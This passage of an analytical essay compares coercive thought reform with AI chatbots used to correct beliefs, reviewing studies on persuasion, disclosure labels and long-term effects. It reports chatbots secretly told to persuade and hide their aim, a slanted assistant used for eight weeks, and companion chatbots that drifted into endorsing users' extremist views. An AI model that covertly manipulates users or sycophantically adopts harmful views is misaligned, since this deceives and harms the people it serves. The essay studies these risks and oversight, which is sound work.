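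Human slowness therefore acted as an accidental safeguard. A persuader who could make only a dozen factual claims in 15 minutes changed people's opinions less. The experiment changed speed and length together, so it can't show which mattered more. Slow, short messages may give people time to think of objections. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that opinions people adopt without much thought usually fade faster, and the AI's effect did not fade faster than the humans'.

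It is less clear how much this limit on speed protected anyone in a cell. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, including the time they spent thinking, but Vincent's cellmates spoke to him, and people commonly speak at around 150 words a minute. They also had him for 10 to 16 hours a day, which gave them time to make up for being slower than an AI. The limit would have mattered more for someone who got only an hour of an official's attention.

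It is also one of the few safeguards that would be easy to restore, because a developer or regulator could cap the length of replies and delay them. The cap would probably have to be tight, since halving the length of the AI's replies in *Just the Facts* did not weaken their effect.

### Does it matter that the corrector is a machine?

Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study did not know what they were talking to, so the results do not show how people react when they know they are talking to a machine. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, with 955 Americans who held either a conspiracy belief or another belief that most experts reject. All of them talked to GPT-4o for two rounds, but the researchers told some that it was an AI and others that it was an "expert."

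Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs, and the label made no significant difference. In the "expert" group, 45% later described their partner in terms that showed they thought it was human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding participants who had detected the AI did not change the result.

Experiments led from Stanford suggest that a person may be easier to resist than an AI. Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *Receptive to AI*, gave about 2,100 people a message arguing against their own view on vaccination, gun control or universal healthcare. Everyone in an experiment read the same text, but the researchers told some readers it came from an AI and others that it came from a human source. People were more open to the opposing view when they thought it came from an AI. They considered the AI better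 informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them, even compared with an expert. Tormala explains in Walsh (2025), *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, that we tend to dismiss people on the other side because we assume they are uninformed and just trying to win.

Both findings can be true because the experiments measured different things. Lu and colleagues mostly asked how willing people were to listen to an opposing view, share it or look for more information. Boissin and colleagues measured what people believed after two rounds of evidence tailored to them. A machine label may help get someone to listen, then stop mattering once the arguments start. There is a hint of this in the dropout rates in Boissin and colleagues' study, where 47.5% of those who thought they were dealing with an expert quit, compared with 42.7% of those who knew it was an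 AI, though people could have quit for other reasons.

The human sources also differed. When Lu and colleagues measured openness, they compared the AI with a social media influencer and an advocacy group. A reader might suspect either of these of having an agenda, but would have less cause to suspect an unnamed expert.

More recent work found that, in at least one setting, an AI persuades people less when they know it is an AI. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited 554 people in the United States and Britain who had negative attitudes toward the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among those who knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The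 same model wrote the replies in both cases, and the researchers had expected the opposite result.

Ballot and colleagues' participants saw the supposed human as more neutral than the AI and less of a threat to their freedom. The researchers suggest that people have grown warier of chatbots and care more about the source when their health is at stake. They removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have made the remaining participants in that group more trusting on average.

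Perceived neutrality could explain most of these results. The AI did better against an advocacy group, worse against a trainee social worker, and worse again when a warning made it look partisan. In an interview with Dolan (2025), *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, Boissin cautions that her study's lack of a source effect does not mean source effects never matter.

A detainee might listen more readily to a machine than to a camp guard, who is far from neutral, but he would know who had put the machine there. Boissin, Lu, Ballot and their colleagues did not test a chatbot that people associate with their jailer. The closest evidence that this association would make a chatbot less persuasive is the partisan warning.

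### Talking the chatbot round

The person can also try to persuade the chatbot. Dukić and colleagues saw this happen when they tested ten chatbots, including general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude and companion apps such as Replika and Nomi, which simulate friendship. Two analysts played people with antisemitic, misogynist or anti-migrant grievances and adapted their messages to the chatbot's replies. They rated 1,800 replies from 1 (no risk) to 5 (endorsing or enabling harm).

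Nomi gave way the most. Its average score rose from 1.4 in the first reply to 2.9 in the tenth, and in some conversations the chatbot went from rejecting extremist claims to adopting them. Slachmuijlder (2026), in *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*, quotes one of these conversations after ten exchanges: "I will no longer defend feminism." Nomi was an extreme case, but most of the other chatbots also softened. Leaving out Arya, a chatbot from the far-right platform Gab that endorsed extremist views from the start, the average score rose from 1.6 to 2.1. When a mainstream chatbot had clearly challenged the user's views, its next reply accepted them without criticism about a quarter of the time.

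Many human correctors would have been harder to sway than an AI. Vincent's cellmates would have put their own release at risk if they had agreed with him after ten exchanges. The developer of a companion app has the opposite incentive, since it wants users to enjoy the conversation and come back.

Nobody had told these chatbots to change the user's mind, so the test measured their default behavior, not how well they would keep to an operator's instructions. Nor did all of them give way. Claude's average score did not change over the ten turns, and it was the only chatbot that consistently calmed the conversations down. An operator could choose such a model, or check each reply with a second model before sending it. Ballot and colleagues used such checks to catch replies that departed from their instructions.

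A chatbot that gives in when a person argues would help someone who is right but harm someone who is wrong. Suppose a deradicalization program used a chatbot as pliable as Nomi. A participant who argued with it for ten exchanges might leave with his extremist beliefs confirmed by the program itself. His resistance would have succeeded but harmed him, just as talking a doctor out of a correct diagnosis would harm a patient.

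### Would an AI catch someone who is pretending?

Feigned compliance was probably the most common form of resistance, but it could lead a prisoner into real collaboration. According to Global Dashboard, the Chinese in Korea started with small admissions. A prisoner would concede that America had faults, then write and sign a list of them, then read it out to a group or on the radio. Schein recalled that most of the men collaborated at some point by doing things that "seemed to them trivial" but were useful to their captors. A chatbot could ask for the same series of small concessions, and a person who only meant to play along could go further than he intended.

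The experiments described here do not show whether an AI would spot a faked change of mind better than a guard would. Nobody asked the participants to fake one, and as volunteers who faced no penalty for disagreeing, they had little reason to.

An AI would have some advantages in detecting a person who was only pretending to have changed his mind. It could compare everything he had written over months and notice that his account of his conversion kept changing. It could also raise an old argument in a new form to see whether he returned to his former reasons. DiGiuseppe and Robison show that software can already do a simpler version of this. They had a language model compare 2,010 conversations in pairs and rank how argumentative each person had been. But a careful pretender doesn't argue, and the model was less reliable at judging dismissiveness, which is closer to what a pretender might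 reveal by accident.

Guards and cellmates can see what a person does when he thinks the lesson is over. They can notice whether he still prays, whom he sits with and how he looks when he recites his confession. The cellmates of Jane Darrow, the Canadian teacher, complained that she was insincere, and they were right. A chatbot that reads only text would miss all of this unless the operator gave it recordings or reports from staff.

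Unlike a detainee without a phone, a person at home could also pretend to be persuaded by having a second chatbot write his side of the conversation, including believable doubts and a gradual change of heart. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of their experiments, but a person can still retype what another screen shows him.

The operator would also struggle to measure how good its detector was. It would need a group of people it knew to be pretending, and successful pretenders don't identify themselves. If it trained the AI on guards' judgments instead, the AI would learn to repeat the guards' mistakes. Țurcanu's group at Pitești had the same problem when they judged a man's sincerity by how hard he hit the next prisoner.

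Even a poor detector could pressure people who believed it worked, as the accusations of insincerity pressured Darrow. A chatbot that accepted her first recitation would have been much easier to fool, and she might have kept more of her old beliefs.

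## What did visible coercion reveal, and what if correction cannot be seen?

The coercion was obvious to anyone in a thought reform cell. Dr. Vincent, the foreign doctor in Shanghai, had chains on his limbs and eight cellmates shouting at him. Someone who asks a general AI assistant about a religious festival and gets a slightly slanted answer has no comparable sign that they are being influenced.

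Open force did terrible harm, but it may also have protected people's beliefs in three ways. A prisoner in chains knew that someone wanted to change his mind, so the force served as a warning. It also gave him an excuse, since he could recite the doctrine and tell himself he was only avoiding punishment. Finally, it gave outsiders evidence to photograph, count and condemn.

### The excuse

Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, tested what happens to people's private opinions when they say something they don't believe. Male students at Stanford spent half an hour loading spools onto a tray and emptying it, then another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then claimed that he needed someone to replace an absent assistant and tell the next participant, a young woman who actually worked for the researchers, that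 the tasks had been fun. He offered some students $1 for this and others $20, a lot of money in 1959. A control group did the tasks but was not asked to praise them.

Afterwards, an interviewer who did not know which group a student was in asked him to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable). The control group's ratings averaged −0.45. Students who had praised the tasks for $20 averaged −0.05, which was not significantly different from the control group. Those who had praised them for $1 averaged +1.35.

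Festinger's explanation was cognitive dissonance, the tension between two conflicting thoughts, such as "the tasks were boring" and "I said they were fun." The tension depends on D / (D + C), where D is everything that clashes with what a person said and C is everything that justifies saying it, including rewards and threats. In a made-up example where D is 4, a small payment that makes C equal to 1 gives a ratio of 0.8, while a large payment that makes C equal to 16 gives 0.2. The well-paid student has a good excuse for his lie, so he has little need to decide that he enjoyed the pegs.

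The theory treats threats like payments. Opinions should change most when the pressure is just enough to make a person speak, and a beating is far more than enough. If this is right, the torturers at Pitești were undermining their own efforts to convert prisoners, while a friendly chatbot that coaxes someone into small statements is using close to the amount of pressure that changes opinions most.

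The experiment was small, with 20 students per group in the final analysis. The researchers excluded 11 of the original 71 students, seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Some of the 11 had refused the job or told the woman the truth, and they were probably less likely to change their minds. Excluding them may have exaggerated the effect of the small payment.

### The replication

Later researchers mostly varied how free people felt to refuse, rather than how much they were paid. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated a 1983 experiment of this kind. "Induced compliance" means getting people to act against their own opinion. The 1983 experiment had only ten people per group, while the replication recruited 4,898 students through 39 laboratories in 19 countries.

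At nearly all the universities, the task was to write arguments for raising tuition fees. Experimenters simply told some students to begin. They reminded others that writing the arguments was completely up to them, and had them sign a form. A comparison group was also free to refuse, but wrote about other policies the university should look into. Everyone then rated the fee increase from 1 (strongly opposed) to 9 (strongly in favor).

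| Group | Average rating of the fee increase | Change since an earlier survey |
|---|---|---|
| Argued for it, reminded of their freedom to refuse | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued for it, told to begin | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote about other policies | 2.14 | +0.47 |

The theory predicted that students who felt free to refuse would change their opinions more, but the reminder made no difference. Writing the arguments made a difference of about half a point, with or without the reminder. The essay writers also felt more conflicted than the comparison group. But those who felt most conflicted supported the fee increase least, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people change their minds to relieve the tension.

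Defenders of cognitive dissonance theory objected that the students whom experimenters told to begin still felt fairly free, rating their freedom to decline at 4.44 out of 9. In *When Replication Fails*, a reply to critics, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) point out that participants in nine earlier studies had felt even freer in the same condition, yet the researchers had still interpreted those results as supporting the theory. They also reviewed about a hundred earlier experiments, which averaged 17 people per group. None of the researchers had registered their plans in advance. Sleegers and colleagues conclude only that this popular test of the theory is unreliable, and do not claim to have disproved the theory itself.

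A reanalysis of the same data, *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, gives the theory more support. It found that essay writers moved toward the position they had defended only if they reported feeling a lot of freedom. However, as Sleegers and colleagues note, students with firm opinions may have both felt pressured and kept their views, so this does not show that feeling free caused the change.

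None of these 39 laboratories retested the $1 and $20 payments, so the evidence for the 1959 result still comes mainly from its original 60 students. The best-supported finding is that people move a little toward a position when they have to argue for it. Festinger and Carlsmith cite experiments from the 1950s in which people who improvised a speech against their own view changed their opinions more than people who listened to the speech or read it from a script.

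This means that pretending to comply may not protect a person's beliefs. Thought reform made people write confessions and self-analyses in their own words, and a chatbot can easily ask for the same thing. It might ask a religious user to explain, for the sake of discussion, why a reasonable person would leave their religion. The effect in the replication was small, and the students still strongly opposed higher fees afterwards, but they had spent no more than five minutes writing.

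We don't yet know whether open force reduces this effect. No university would let researchers use real force, and even the students who were told to begin could refuse. The prison cases do not support a strong version of the claim. Jane Darrow, the Canadian teacher, had a very good excuse for everything she recited, but she still came to believe much of it.

The excuse of having been coerced may have been more useful after release. A former prisoner could blame his confession on the chains, which may be one reason most of Lifton's Western subjects soon dropped their new beliefs, though going home to people who disagreed with those beliefs would have had the same effect. Someone whose opinions had shifted over months of pleasant conversation would have no such excuse. He would probably think he had changed his own mind, and so have less reason to reconsider. This is a guess that none of these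 experiments tests.

### The warning

Psychologists have two main explanations for why people resist when they notice pressure. The first is reactance, in which people get angry and resist because they feel that someone is taking away their freedom to decide. The second is persuasion knowledge, in which people recognize that someone is trying to persuade them. This can lead them to resist without anger, as when a shopper discounts a salesman's compliment.

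A prisoner had plenty of reason for both. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether a written notice can have some of the same effect. The researchers had 1,500 British adults each talk to GPT-5.6 Terra about one of 60 policy issues, and presented the chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They instructed the chatbot to persuade people with facts and evidence, and not to disclose that goal.

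One group saw no notice. Another saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a statement that they were talking to a chatbot, followed by a banner that stayed on screen throughout the chat. For the intent disclosure group, the researchers added to the card that the chatbot had instructions to change the reader's opinion, and in which direction. They also quoted part of those instructions and disclosed that the chatbot was supposed to hide its aim. Participants had to keep the card open for at least ten seconds.

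Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no notice, 13.1 with identity disclosure, and 6.3 with intent disclosure. The chatbot had the same instructions every time and no information about which notice a person had seen, so the difference came from what people knew. Intent disclosure was estimated to reduce persuasion on all 60 issues.

People who had read the instructions were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, and they argued back more in their heads. They were hardly any angrier, and average anger stayed below 2 on a seven-point scale in every group. This looks more like persuasion knowledge than reactance, although Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured these reactions after the change in opinion and so cannot show that the reactions caused the change. People who knew the chatbot's aim stayed slightly longer than those who had seen no notice, so they did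 not protect themselves by leaving early.

A warning does not have to reveal anything about the particular chatbot. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. Their two experiments involved 3,208 Americans. GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy in one experiment, and Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions in the other.

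On average, the warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. The effect was modest, about 2 points on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the AI would take made no significant difference. General trust in AI did not fall significantly, so the warnings seem to have made people more careful in this conversation without putting them off AI.

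The bias warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment cut persuasion by 28%. People who read it also trusted chatbots a little less in general and were less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again. A lighter version, without the photograph of Sam Altman, still cut persuasion by 23%.

In that experiment, the people who resisted the chatbot better after a warning were mostly holding on to mistakes, because the chatbot had been instructed to be truthful and was arguing against economic misconceptions. Open force had the same drawback, since a visible attempt at conversion can put people on guard against true claims as well as false ones.

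### When announcing the aim made little difference

One experiment seems to contradict these results. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues told some conspiracy believers beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and detected no loss of persuasion.

| Experiment | What people learned beforehand | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | They would be talking to an AI | No meaningful difference |
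| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The AI's aim, its instructions and the order to hide its aim | Cut by about half |
| Orchinik and Rand | AI can be prompted to persuade and may be selective | Cut by 46% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT is biased against their party | Cut by 28% |
| Costello and colleagues | The AI would try to change their minds | No detectable difference |

The contradiction is partly due to sample size, since only 132 people in *Just the Facts* received the announcement. The plausible range for its effect runs from 6.1 points less persuasion to 2.5 points more. A 28% cut, or about 3 points, is well within that range, while a cut of one half, or 5.5 points, is only just inside it. The announcement could therefore have worked about as well as the bias warning, but probably not as well as the full intent disclosure.

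If there is a real difference, the kind of belief may explain it. On a policy question, someone who knows that the chatbot is taking sides can reasonably suspect that it has left out the other side's best points. A conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, and good evidence against it is just as good when it comes from someone with an agenda. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs. But the economic misconceptions in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment were also largely factual, and a warning still helped people resist.

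Another possible explanation is that participants in the British experiment reacted more to the deceit than to the persuasion, because they learned that the chatbot had instructions to hide its aim. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the whole card at once, so they cannot separate the two. Revealing such instructions can't be essential, though, because Orchinik and Rand got a similar reduction without it.

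The aim may also have been obvious in *Just the Facts*. Someone who has just described his theory and receives a detailed rebuttal can see that it is meant to change his mind, so the announcement may have added little.

I suspect a notice works only if it gives people a reason to doubt the chatbot's honesty, and that telling them its aim is not enough. The three notices that worked mentioned bias, selective evidence or concealment, while the one in *Just the Facts* announced only an aim. The comparison is loose because the experiments also differed in their models, topics and participants. Researchers could test the idea properly by showing both kinds of notice to people discussing the same beliefs.

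Even suspicious people changed their minds to some extent. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments on conspiracy beliefs, with 2,594 participants, and found that the dialogues worked better on people who trusted AI more. But among people with fairly low trust, belief still fell by 10.7 points more than in a comparison group. In the British experiment, half of the effect remained when a card explained exactly what the chatbot was doing.

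### What European law requires

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, but it does not prescribe a design for the notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran their experiment in the last week of July, just before the rule took effect, and made their label more prominent than many companies' labels are likely to be.

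The AI label did not reduce persuasion, probably because it told people what they already knew. In every group, including those who saw no label, 98% to 99% of participants said they had talked to an AI chatbot. So this result does not show that people respond to an AI exactly as they would to a person. Ballot and colleagues found that a chatbot persuaded vaccine skeptics less when they knew it was an AI than when they thought it was human.

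Labels on written messages have done no better, even when readers had no other way of knowing who wrote them. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read short AI-written arguments about policies such as paying college athletes. The arguments changed support by almost 10 points on average, whether the label named an AI, a human expert or nobody. Most people believed the labels (92% said they did), so disbelief does not explain the result. The researchers collected the data in 2024 and chose issues that were not very polarizing, so reactions may be different now or on other topics.

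Identity disclosure is still useful, for instance when a program uses fake human accounts, because people cannot weigh a source properly if they are wrong about what it is. But it does not replace the warning that prisoners got from open force, because it does not reveal whether someone has told the assistant to talk its user out of his religion.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from a separate EU regulation on political advertising. It requires advertisers to label political ads, name the sponsor and explain how they use any personal data to choose their audience. The regulation does not cover chatbots, but similar rules for belief correction would require telling the user who the operator is, which belief it wants to change and what instructions it has given the AI.

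People may start to ignore such a notice after seeing it many times, which the experiment could not test because it covered only one conversation. Operators would also have a motive to avoid the notice, even if their message were accurate, because participants who read the instructions judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and favored stronger penalties for it. A health agency that openly used a chatbot to correct a dangerous rumor might lose persuasive power and goodwill.

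The operator also writes the notice, so the operator can lie in it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Such rules could work against a company or a political campaign in a country with independent regulators. They would do much less against a government that runs the program and controls the regulator. A prisoner could tell from the locked door that his captors wanted something, whether or not they were honest.

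### What outsiders would need to see

In Xinjiang, outsiders could work out what was happening from buildings with guard towers, budgets for guards and food, and relatives who had stopped answering the phone. An operator that corrects beliefs through a popular assistant needs no new buildings and few extra staff, and it doesn't have to cut anyone off from their family.

A journalist who asked users whether their assistant had steered them would get many sincere but wrong answers. In the British experiment, the chatbot was instructed to hide its aim in every conversation, and a third of the participants had read about this instruction. Yet average agreement that it had tried to manipulate them was only 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, and average agreement that it had deceived them was 1.9. Almost 30% of the participants who had seen no AI label remembered seeing one.

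Saved conversations are better evidence than memories, but one transcript proves little, because an assistant that gives five good reasons for a policy may be following secret instructions or just answering the question. To tell the difference, an outsider needs a comparison, such as the same model's answer to the same question without the operator's instructions.

A journalist could open test accounts and look for a slant, which would work well if the operator steered everyone. If it steered only one user in 1,000, and the journalist had 100 test accounts that resembled a random sample of users, the chance that at least one was steered would be 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. Reaching 95% would take about 3,000 accounts. If the operator picked people by their history, such as years of questions about prayer times, new accounts might never qualify. Real users who belong to the targeted group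 and agree to share their conversations would then be more useful than thousands of test accounts.

An inspector with legal powers could ask for more:

- **Instructions.** The inspector would need the exact text that the assistant received for particular users on particular dates, with proof that it was the text in use.
- **Training.** An operator can train a slant into the model and leave the instructions clean, so the inspector would also need access to the model and records of how the developer changed it.
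- **Selection.** The rules for deciding whom to steer would show whether the operator had singled out a religion or an ethnic group.
- **Results.** An operator that wants to know whether its program works has to measure beliefs before and after, preferably against people it left alone.

An AI program's records of its results may be the closest equivalent to a camp's list of detainees. Officials in Ruichang put their targets for Falun Gong practitioners in writing, and those documents later helped outsiders understand the campaign. Managers of an AI program would probably want similar figures, which would be hard to explain as ordinary customer service.

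An inspector with this kind of access could learn more than a visitor to a camp, where officials can rehearse the detainees and repaint the walls. She could rerun a real conversation without the AI's instructions and see what changed. But she would first need a reason to look, and without a camp there may be nothing to raise suspicion.

It is also unclear how much the public would care. People may not respond to a spreadsheet showing that a million users have become six points less attached to their religion as they do to a photograph of a frightened detainee. The participants who read the chatbot's secret instructions learned that they themselves were the target, yet their approval of the campaign's methods fell by only a third of a point on a seven-point scale.

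## What changes when the corrector is always present?

Human-run re-education paused when teachers finished their lessons and officials went home, and most camps and prisons eventually released people. In the Xinjiang camps, indoctrination lasted anywhere from days to more than a year, according to Human Rights Watch.

Prisoners in human-run re-education could have very little time away from the people correcting them. Dr. Vincent, the foreign doctor in Shanghai, shared his cell with the people who were reforming him, so they were still there when the day's study session ended. The important break for him was his release, and most of the Western prisoners Lifton studied drifted back toward their old beliefs once they were home. An AI on a person's phone could keep correcting them at home.

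The effect of a corrector's constant presence depends largely on whether the person can avoid listening. An official in someone's home is hard to ignore, but an assistant on a phone does nothing until its owner opens it.

### Officials who moved in

The Chinese government has tried something close to constant presence with human staff. Human Rights Watch (2018) describes how the practice grew in Xinjiang. From 2014, the authorities sent 200,000 cadres (employees of the government and other state bodies) to visit and monitor people. In October 2016, they started a campaign called "Becoming Family", in which about 110,000 officials visited mostly Muslim households in southern Xinjiang every two months.

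In December 2017, more than a million cadres lived in people's homes for a week, mainly in the countryside. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, describes that week as a test run for the regular home stays that began in early 2018. CNN (2018) reported that the visitors were mostly Han Chinese and had learned to call themselves "relatives".

The required time varied by place:

| Where | Requirement in 2018 | Share of days |
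|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang as a whole | At least 5 days every two months | 8% |
| Wensu county | At least 8 days a month for each cadre | 26% |
| Bayin'gholin prefecture | Up to 14 days a month for each family | Up to 46% |

Under the regional minimum, the official was away for about 11 days out of 12. Even the strictest of these rules left a family alone for more than half the month. But officials were also supposed to visit on public holidays and for weddings, funerals and birthdays, according to The Irish Times' *'Become family'*. A family's religious customs are easy to see on these occasions. A government worker told the newspaper that leaders wanted more frequent and longer stays.

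During a stay, the cadres asked about the family's religion and political views and reported anything unusual. They taught Mandarin, promoted "Xi Jinping Thought" and had families sing the national anthem. They also swept yards, planted seedlings and helped people claim benefits, whether or not anyone had asked. The authorities wanted cadres to do the political work in "heart-to-heart" talks about everyday life. Human Rights Watch found no evidence that families could refuse the visits.

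It is unknown whether officials' stays with families changed anyone's beliefs, because a family hosting an official had good reason to say it agreed with him. Maya Wang, a researcher at Human Rights Watch, expected the stays to deepen resentment.

A shortage of staff protected people outside the camps less than one might expect, because the authorities drafted people who already had jobs to carry out the home stays. At the regional minimum, a million cadres would spend 30 million days a year in other people's homes. In Wensu, cadres took their own bedding to a villager's house after a day at the office.

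The cadres spent less than half of those 30 million days on persuasion, because they also had to eat, sleep and do chores. An AI system costs its operator almost nothing while nobody is talking to it, so the operator can keep it available all the time while paying for little more than the conversations.

In another way, though, the official was a more powerful presence than a chatbot would be. While he was in the house, relatives had to be careful about what they said to one another, because he might report it. A chatbot wouldn't have this effect unless people thought the phone was recording them.

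### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

The strongest test of constant AI presence is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

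Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's opinions vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the change was 1 percentage point after the secret persuasion and 21 after the open conversation.

The effect of the secret persuasion could be zero. If the three groups were about the same size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of almost 0.09 standard deviations. By this rough calculation, the true effect is unlikely to be much above 0.12, a third of the open conversation's effect. If the 0.034 is real and keeps building up at the same rate for a year without fading, it would reach only about 0.22.

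The comparison does favor the open conversation in one respect, because it came at the end and its effect had less time to fade. In their 2025 study of British adults, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the effect of the open conversation faded at that rate, it would still be about 0.13 to 0.15 after a month, roughly four times that of the secret persuasion.

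The secret persuasion may have had so little effect because it was secret, or because the policy seldom came up. Velez and colleagues' two persuasive treatments differed in both respects, so comparing them can't separate these explanations, but other experiments suggest that secrecy wasn't the main reason. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's British experiment, a chatbot told to hide its aim still moved opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 when the whole conversation was about the policy. But participants knew that a campaign had sent the chatbot, so its aim was only partly hidden.

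Steering can also work well when people seek advice on the very thing the operator wants to influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep, using either a search engine or an AI agent. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Persuasion by the AI nearly tripled the rate at which people chose those books. Choosing a book matters much less than giving up a political belief, though, and many people probably had no firm preference beforehand.

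If the policy rarely came up, the average could also reflect a larger effect on a few people. If only one user in ten mentioned it, an average change of 0.034 across all users would be consistent with a change of 0.34 among those who did, about as much as the open conversation produced.

Many people can go eight weeks without asking a chatbot about economic policy, but a devout user might ask about prayer times, fasting or food several times a week. An operator that wanted to weaken that user's religious beliefs would have many more chances to do so. But devout people may hold their beliefs much more firmly than most people hold their views on economic policy, and Velez and colleagues did not test beliefs of that kind.

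### When a person cannot stop listening

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) makes a similar argument. He accepts that AI now out-argues expert humans in experiments, but he finds no evidence of comparable persuasion in the real world and thinks this is because AI can't make people listen.

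Chatbots meant to prevent extremism also have to attract users. CAPRI, a French organization that helps families who fear a relative is being drawn into extremism, offers a chatbot that gives advice and refers people to specialists. Champion reports that the chatbot has about 50 users a month and that about 20% of them genuinely need help.

Ordinary use of an AI assistant gives less cause for concern. Most people who talk to one want help with something other than correcting their beliefs, and they can change the subject, close the window or switch to a competitor.

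There is much less reason for reassurance when people can't refuse to take part, because the operator could force the openly persuasive conversation that Velez and colleagues say a chatbot can't impose. A camp official could make a detainee talk to a chatbot every morning and choose the topic. A court could make weekly sessions a condition of release. An agency that people depend on for housing or benefits could require the conversation before letting them reach the application form.

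Getting people to receive the message made up most of the cost in Chen and colleagues' recruitment trial, and a compulsory program largely solves that problem because its audience is captive. The 0.36 from the open conversation is therefore a more sensible starting point for such a program than the 0.034 from ordinary use. No trial has tested this inference, and the true effect on captive people could be smaller or larger.

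The effect could be smaller in captivity because detainees may be less willing to accept what they hear. A detainee knows that his jailers chose the chatbot, and he may hate them. They can make him type, but he can think about something else and give the answers they want. Participants in survey experiments agreed to take part and have no such grudge.

The effect could be larger because an operator with captive listeners can do things no researcher would be allowed to do. The operator can run sessions for hours every day, keep people from checking what the chatbot tells them, and punish those who disagree. Vincent's captors did all of this without AI, and he came to accept much of what they told him. The hardest thing to predict is how much a better arguer would add to that pressure.

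Researchers could answer part of the question without holding anyone captive. They could pay volunteers to have an openly persuasive conversation every week for eight weeks, and compare them with people who had only one. This would show whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate, but not what captivity does, because the volunteers would be free to leave.

### Does repetition make the change last?

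Constant presence would be most useful to an operator if the effect of a conversation wears off and the next one can restore it. Effects often do wear off. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiment, more than half of the change in policy opinions had gone within a month, but the effect of Costello and colleagues' debunking dialogues lasted at least two months.

Factual misconceptions seem to fall in between. Corbett and Tangen (2026), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, recruited 375 people who firmly believed something false about psychology. Some discussed it with an AI that tailored its answers to them, some read a standard textbook-style correction, and the rest had a neutral conversation with an AI. The tailored dialogue lowered belief more than the textbook-style correction did, both at first and after ten days. After two months the two had about the same effect, although both groups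 still believed the misconception less than the neutral-conversation group did.

The textbook group's result also helps show how a tailored AI dialogue compares with a good generic rebuttal, a question the debunking experiments left open. The dialogue had a temporary advantage over the textbook. It isn't clear how much of that advantage came from tailoring, since the textbook readers also had nobody to talk to. Corbett and Tangen suggest that AI tutoring should include spaced reinforcement, meaning repeated lessons with time in between. An operator that wanted to correct beliefs could easily schedule such lessons with software.

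A rough calculation shows why the gap between conversations could matter. If 40% of a conversation's effect is left after a month, and the effect keeps shrinking at the same rate, 81% would remain after a week and 16% after two months, the usual interval between home stays in Xinjiang. An official who came every two months would have little earlier effect to build on, while a chatbot that talked to someone every week could build on most of it.

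Real effects don't fade exactly as this formula predicts. In the 2026 experiments that compared AI with debaters, about 15% of the AI's effect remained after roughly ten months, when the formula would predict almost none. Later conversations may also achieve less than the first, because the chatbot has already used its best arguments. The eight-week field experiment found little sign that the effects of brief, incidental arguments build up, but it did not repeat the open conversation that worked so well.

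Repetition might also be better at weakening a belief than at replacing it with another. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment with 1,968 people in which GPT-4 tried to make participants more or less sure of their views on issues such as housing and immigration. Conversations meant to weaken people's views made them less confident for up to 21 days, while those meant to strengthen views had no detectable effect.

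That would limit an operator that wants converts, but it may not apply to every kind of belief. People who already feel sure of a view have little room to become surer. When Costello and colleagues' chatbots argued for conspiracy theories that people were undecided about, belief rose by more than 13 points in one experiment. An operator might therefore weaken the old belief until the person is unsure, then promote a new one. The experiments don't show whether the two steps would work in sequence.

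Doubt might be enough for some purposes. A government that wants people to stop attending a mosque or a protest may not need them to believe anything new.

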